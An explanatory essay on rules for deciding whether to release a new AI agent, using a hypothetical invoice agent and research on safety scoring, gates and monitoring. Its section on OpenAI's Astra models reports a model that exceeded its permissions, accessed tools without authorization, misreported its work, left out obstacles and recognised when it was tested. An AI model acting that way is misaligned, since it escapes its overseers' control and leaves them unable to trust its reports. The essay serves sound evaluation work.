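The intervals are paired by task. The candidate passed 40 tasks that the current agent failed, and the current agent passed 20 that the candidate failed. On 24 tasks, only the candidate made unsupported claims, and on 28, only the current agent did. Only the candidate needed human intervention on 32 tasks, and only the current agent needed it on 80. The candidate's 12 unsafe runs and the current agent's 4 were all on different tasks.

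Four common rules give three different verdicts on this trial.

| Rule | Verdict | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Release the candidate | Small, frequent costs that share a unit, such as minutes |
| Safety multiplier | Release the candidate | Scoring single runs whose work is worthless if the agent acted unsafely |
| Gate on every metric | Neither agent is good enough | A first purchase, or legal and contractual limits |
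| Primary test with margins | Hold the candidate back | Replacing an agent that already works acceptably |

### Weighted sum

A weighted sum starts from the success rate and subtracts a penalty for each kind of problem. With weights of 0.5 for unsupported claims, 1 for unsafe attempts and 0.2 for interventions, the scores are

current agent: 0.62 − 0.5 × 0.12 − 1 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.490

candidate: 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.11 − 1 × 0.03 − 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.549.

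The weights set how many successful tasks it takes to offset one run with an unsafe attempt. At a weight of 1, it takes one. If a success saves the finance manager 30 minutes, the formula treats an unsafe attempt as the loss of 30 minutes of her time. That is fair for a draft payment she can delete, but far too low for a bank statement sent to a stranger. The candidate would lose only if the weight on unsafe attempts were almost 4 or higher.

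In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) train agents using a weighted sum of four scores. Each run is scored from −1 to 1 on its choice of tools, the inputs to those tools, the final response and helpfulness. Breaking a non-negotiable criterion is penalised in the score it belongs to, but the other three scores can still make up for it. With equal weights, a run with −1 on one score and 1 on the rest gets 0.5 overall.

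This makes sense in training, where a model learns from small differences in reward and a bad run in a simulation harms nobody. Loye and colleagues also chose their weights by trying several settings and comparing the results. A team deciding on a release can't do that, because it would be choosing the weights after seeing which agent scores best under them.

### Safety as a multiplier

In *ClawTrack*, Wu and colleagues multiply the score of each run by a safety value, which is 0 if the agent seriously broke a policy and 1 otherwise:

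task score = safety × (0.80 × completion + 0.20 × recovery from tool errors)

An invoice run with 0.95 for completion and 0.80 for recovery scores 0.92. If the agent also attempted a forbidden payment and the grader treated it as a serious violation, the run would score 0. To pass, a run needs a task score of at least 0.75 and a process score of at least 0.60. The process score is the average rating of how well the agent worked in each turn.

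The multiplier penalizes an unsafe run heavily, but it can have little effect on the score for a whole trial. An unsafe run scores the same as a failed one, so it removes at most one success from the agent's total. Even if all 12 of the candidate's unsafe runs were otherwise successful and none of the current agent's were, the candidate's success rate would drop only from 67% to 64%, which is still above the current agent's 62%.

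Repeated runs can weaken the rule further. Wu and colleagues run each task three times and report both pass@3 and pass^3. Under pass@3, which needs only one success, an agent could act unsafely in two runs and still get full credit if the third succeeds. Pass^3 prevents this by requiring all three runs to succeed.

The process threshold removed 21.2% of passes as lucky. In one example, the agent made irrelevant searches for eight turns before finding the right answer, so it received a perfect task score but a process score of 0.38. It's debatable whether such a run should count against an invoice agent, because the manager still gets a correct reconciliation and the cost figure already includes the wasted searches. If the worry is that the agent might fail next time, running the task again tests that directly.

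### A gate on every metric

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to production, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. To move to production, the invoice agent might need a success rate of at least 65%, with material unsupported claims in at most 15% of tasks, unsafe attempts in at most 2% of runs and interventions in at most 25% of tasks.

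The candidate fails the third gate, and the current agent fails the first and the last. Perhaps the company should use neither, but that is little help if it has to process its invoices tomorrow. Gates test whether an agent is good enough, which is the right test when there is no existing agent to compare it with.

Each extra gate gives an acceptable agent another chance to fail by bad luck. The plan should also state whether the observed rate or the whole confidence interval has to clear the gate. The candidate's observed success rate of 67% clears a gate of 65%, but its interval of about 62% to 72% extends below the gate.

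A team that sets gates only for safety may approve an agent that doesn't work. Loye and colleagues compared their method with another training method on the model Qwen3-14B. The other method lowered the average risk score to 11.8%, compared with 24.8% for theirs. But the resulting model scored 0.2% on a standard tool-calling test, so its risk score was low mainly because it could hardly do anything.

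### A primary test with margins

Under the fourth rule, the candidate must be better than the current agent on the primary metric and no more than a set margin worse on the others. The plan might allow unsupported claims to rise by 3 points, unsafe attempts by 1 point and interventions by 5 points.

The rise in success is unlikely to be due to chance, since equally good agents would produce a split as uneven as 40 to 20 only about 1% of the time. The intervals for unsupported claims and interventions stay within their margins. But unsafe attempts could have risen by as much as 4 points, so the candidate fails.

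The candidate fails because the team can't rule out a rise of more than 1 point. The 12 to 4 split doesn't prove that the candidate is more dangerous, since two equally safe agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The rule puts the burden of proof on the new agent, which seems right when the old one already works.

The trial was too small for that margin, though. If the candidate had also made unsafe attempts in only four runs, again on different tasks, the interval would have been −1.4 to +1.4 points and the candidate would still have failed. With both agents at a true rate of 1%, the team would need about 1,570 tasks for an 80% chance of passing. The team should do this calculation before the trial, when it can still add tasks or reconsider the margin.

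The rule also lets a bad agent pass if the current agent is just as bad. For replacing a working agent, the best choice is probably the fourth rule plus fixed limits on serious unsafe actions.

### Who should set the weights and margins?

The people who will live with the consequences should set the limits for release. The finance manager knows how many false statements she can tolerate in her emails, and whoever is responsible for the company's security should set the limits on unsafe attempts. The candidate's developers can explain how it fails and what a fix would require, but they shouldn't choose the limits because they have an interest in the result.

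It helps to convert percentages into event counts, because a security officer can judge 20 more unsafe runs a month much more easily than a margin of 1 percentage point.

All of this has to happen before the first run. In the weighted sum, the candidate wins by 0.462 to 0.461 if unsafe attempts have a weight of 3.9, but the current agent wins by 0.460 to 0.459 if the weight is 4.0. Anyone who has seen the results can therefore pick the winner by making a small, defensible change to the weight.

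If a trial reveals a danger that nobody had considered, the team can tighten a limit immediately. It should loosen a limit only for a new trial with new tasks. If an executive decides to release an agent that failed, the record should include the executive's name and reasons.

### Why "no unsafe attempts" favours small trials

A release rule that allows no unsafe attempts gives suppliers a reason to test less, because more runs give an agent more chances to fail. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% has a 14% chance of making at least one unsafe attempt in 30 runs and a 78% chance in 300 runs (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). It would pass the 300-run trial 22% of the time, about as often as an agent with ten times that rate (5%) would pass the 30-run trial (21%).

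The remedy is to choose the highest acceptable rate of unsafe runs and let the permitted number grow with the size of the trial. The table uses a limit of 2%, with at most a 5% chance of passing an agent whose true rate is that high.

| Runs | Unsafe runs allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 47% | 5% |
| 400 | 3 | 86% | 4% |
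| 1,000 | 12 | over 99% | 4% |

An agent that rarely attempts unsafe actions now benefits from a longer trial. The current invoice agent had four unsafe runs out of 400. It would narrowly fail despite this observed rate of 1%, and more runs would probably settle whether it should pass.

### Gates by severity

Suppose that 11 of the candidate's 12 unsafe runs involved unauthorised draft payments, and in the other it emailed a bank statement to an outsider. All four of the current agent's unsafe runs involved unauthorised draft payments. Pan and colleagues define risk as the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the same product from 1 to get a safety score, with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If the drafts are low severity and the leaked statement is high, the candidate scores 0.991 and the current agent 0.998.

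Both scores look excellent, and the leak counts only as much as four drafts. Separate gates for different levels of severity avoid this problem.

| Unsafe action | Gate |
|---|---|
| Easily undone and affects only the company, such as a draft payment | At most 3 runs in 400 |
| Irreversible or affects outsiders, such as a leaked bank statement | One attempt delays the release until the team has fixed the cause and the agent has passed a trial on new tasks |
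| Unacceptable even once in 10,000 runs, such as emptying the company's account | Software outside the model blocks the action, and the team tests the block directly |

The second gate allows no attempts, so it could also favour small trials. To prevent this, the plan should require a minimum number of opportunities, such as 300 runs in which the agent could have emailed an outsider. A trial can't provide enough evidence for the third kind of action, because showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without an attempt.

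### Decisions between yes and no

A candidate that fails one gate may still be useful under tighter conditions. The team could take away the invoice agent's permission to save draft payments and let it email only addresses on an approved list. These limits would have stopped the harm in all 12 unsafe runs, and they don't depend on the model's judgment.

However, reducing the agent's permissions creates a new configuration. Pan and colleagues warn that earlier evidence may no longer be valid after such a change, and recommend retesting whatever it affects. The team should rerun the tasks that need drafts or emails, because some of the candidate's successes may have depended on them.

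Another option is to give the candidate only to accountants who already review every reconciliation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, yet unacceptable if nobody does.

It could also require approval for risky actions. Reviewing those actions uses up some of the time saved by fewer interventions. Approval is also weaker protection than it looks, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command.

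In a staged release, the agent first handles a small share of the work and gets more if nothing goes wrong. The number of runs in a stage matters more than its length in weeks. If the first stage is 5% of 2,000 monthly runs, it covers 100 runs a month. If the true rate of unsafe runs is 3%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of those 100 will be unsafe. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance is only 39%, and the stage would need about 600 runs to raise it to 95%.

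The team should decide in advance what would make it go back to the old agent, and keep that agent ready. Going back stops further harm but can't undo what the new agent has already done, such as sending an email, so a staged release is best for problems that people can reverse.

### OpenAI's Astra decisions

OpenAI made several such decisions in the autumn of 2026. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified the company's Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra that month, with restrictions and stronger safeguards. Unlike a gate on unsafe attempts, the Critical level concerns what a model can do. OpenAI can still release a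 model that reaches this level, but the model needs tighter controls.

At the end of September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. These problems correspond closely to unsafe action attempts and unsupported claims.

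Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better at working without human help. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) adds that OpenAI designed the model not to give up easily when it met obstacles, and that the model tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. The persistence that helps an agent finish its tasks may therefore also lead it to exceed its permissions. The invented candidate is similar, with higher task success, fewer interventions and more unsafe action attempts.

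On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment evaluations. But both new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

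OpenAI released the models with tighter default limits on cybersecurity help, and acknowledged that this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. It planned to give the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a separately approved group. Before expanding its own use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

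It is unclear which rule OpenAI followed. OpenAI gave poor reporting as one of two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, but it released GPT-6.2, which did worse than GPT-6 on one measure of reporting. Perhaps that decline was within an acceptable margin, or perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse.

The names of many of the measures are public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users about coding work, handling a broken search tool, and forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the company's own internal use. It also covers outside tests by AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and its October report on two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both have a section on "blocker deception".

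Coverage of the GPT-6.1 decision in Bloomberg, Origo and The Citizen (*OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*) includes no failure rates, thresholds or numbers of runs. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company has "an extremely high bar" for releases, but outsiders cannot check how high it is without such numbers.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores as meaning that OpenAI is losing ground, though this isn't a measurement. A new model that recognises tests could still stay within every margin in the trial and be worse in use.

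### Do trial scores predict use?

The best evidence comes from software. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The analysis focused on changes that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

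Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34% approval would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The agents scored on average 24 points lower with human review than with the tests, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

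Some rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or didn't fix the original problem. The study covers only three projects and models up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents couldn't respond to feedback, as a human developer normally would. Newer agents, or the same ones with better instructions, might do much better.

Automatic tests can also reject valid work, partly because developers may write them to check one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains. This seems to have been rare in the METR sample, where maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 tasks and found valid work for only one task.

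METR also cites its 2025 finding that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. The gap between tests and human review may explain part of the slowdown, though METR claims only that it makes the result slightly less surprising.

For the invoice agent, the manager should therefore review some of the runs that passed. If she would accept 85% of the current agent's passed work but only 75% of the candidate's, their usable success rates would be 53% and 50%, and the candidate would no longer lead. Such a difference is plausible, because METR found GPT-5's code quality considerably worse than the Anthropic models'. Reviewing 50 passed runs from each agent gives only a rough answer, since chance alone could easily produce a gap of ten points.

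### What to monitor after release

After release, most tasks have no rubric, so the team can't measure success as it did in the trial. It can track how often people accept the agent's work unchanged, repair it or redo it. It can also grade a random sample each month with a new rubric, and rerun a fixed set of trial tasks, which may reveal that the provider has changed the model.

Unsafe attempts need the same definition and logging point as in the trial. Pan and colleagues also recommend tracking how long it takes to detect and contain a problem, how many serious actions the monitoring missed, how many false alarms it raised, and what share of unsafe actions it stopped before they had an outside effect. The response should depend on severity, ranging from extra logging, to a pause or human confirmation, to blocking the action or isolating the agent.

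Every count needs a denominator, such as runs or hours of work. Pan and colleagues show this with 479 disengagements of self-driving cars in California, where the four companies rank differently by total events than by events per mile. A company whose agent handles twice as many invoices in December should expect about twice as many incidents, even if the agent hasn't changed.

Incidents also tend to cluster, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling, with an estimated slope of −0.021 and a standard error of 0.011. Allowing for the extra variation between months raised the standard error to 0.016, and the data no longer gave good evidence of a decline. An invoice team should therefore be slow to give the agent more permissions after three quiet weeks.
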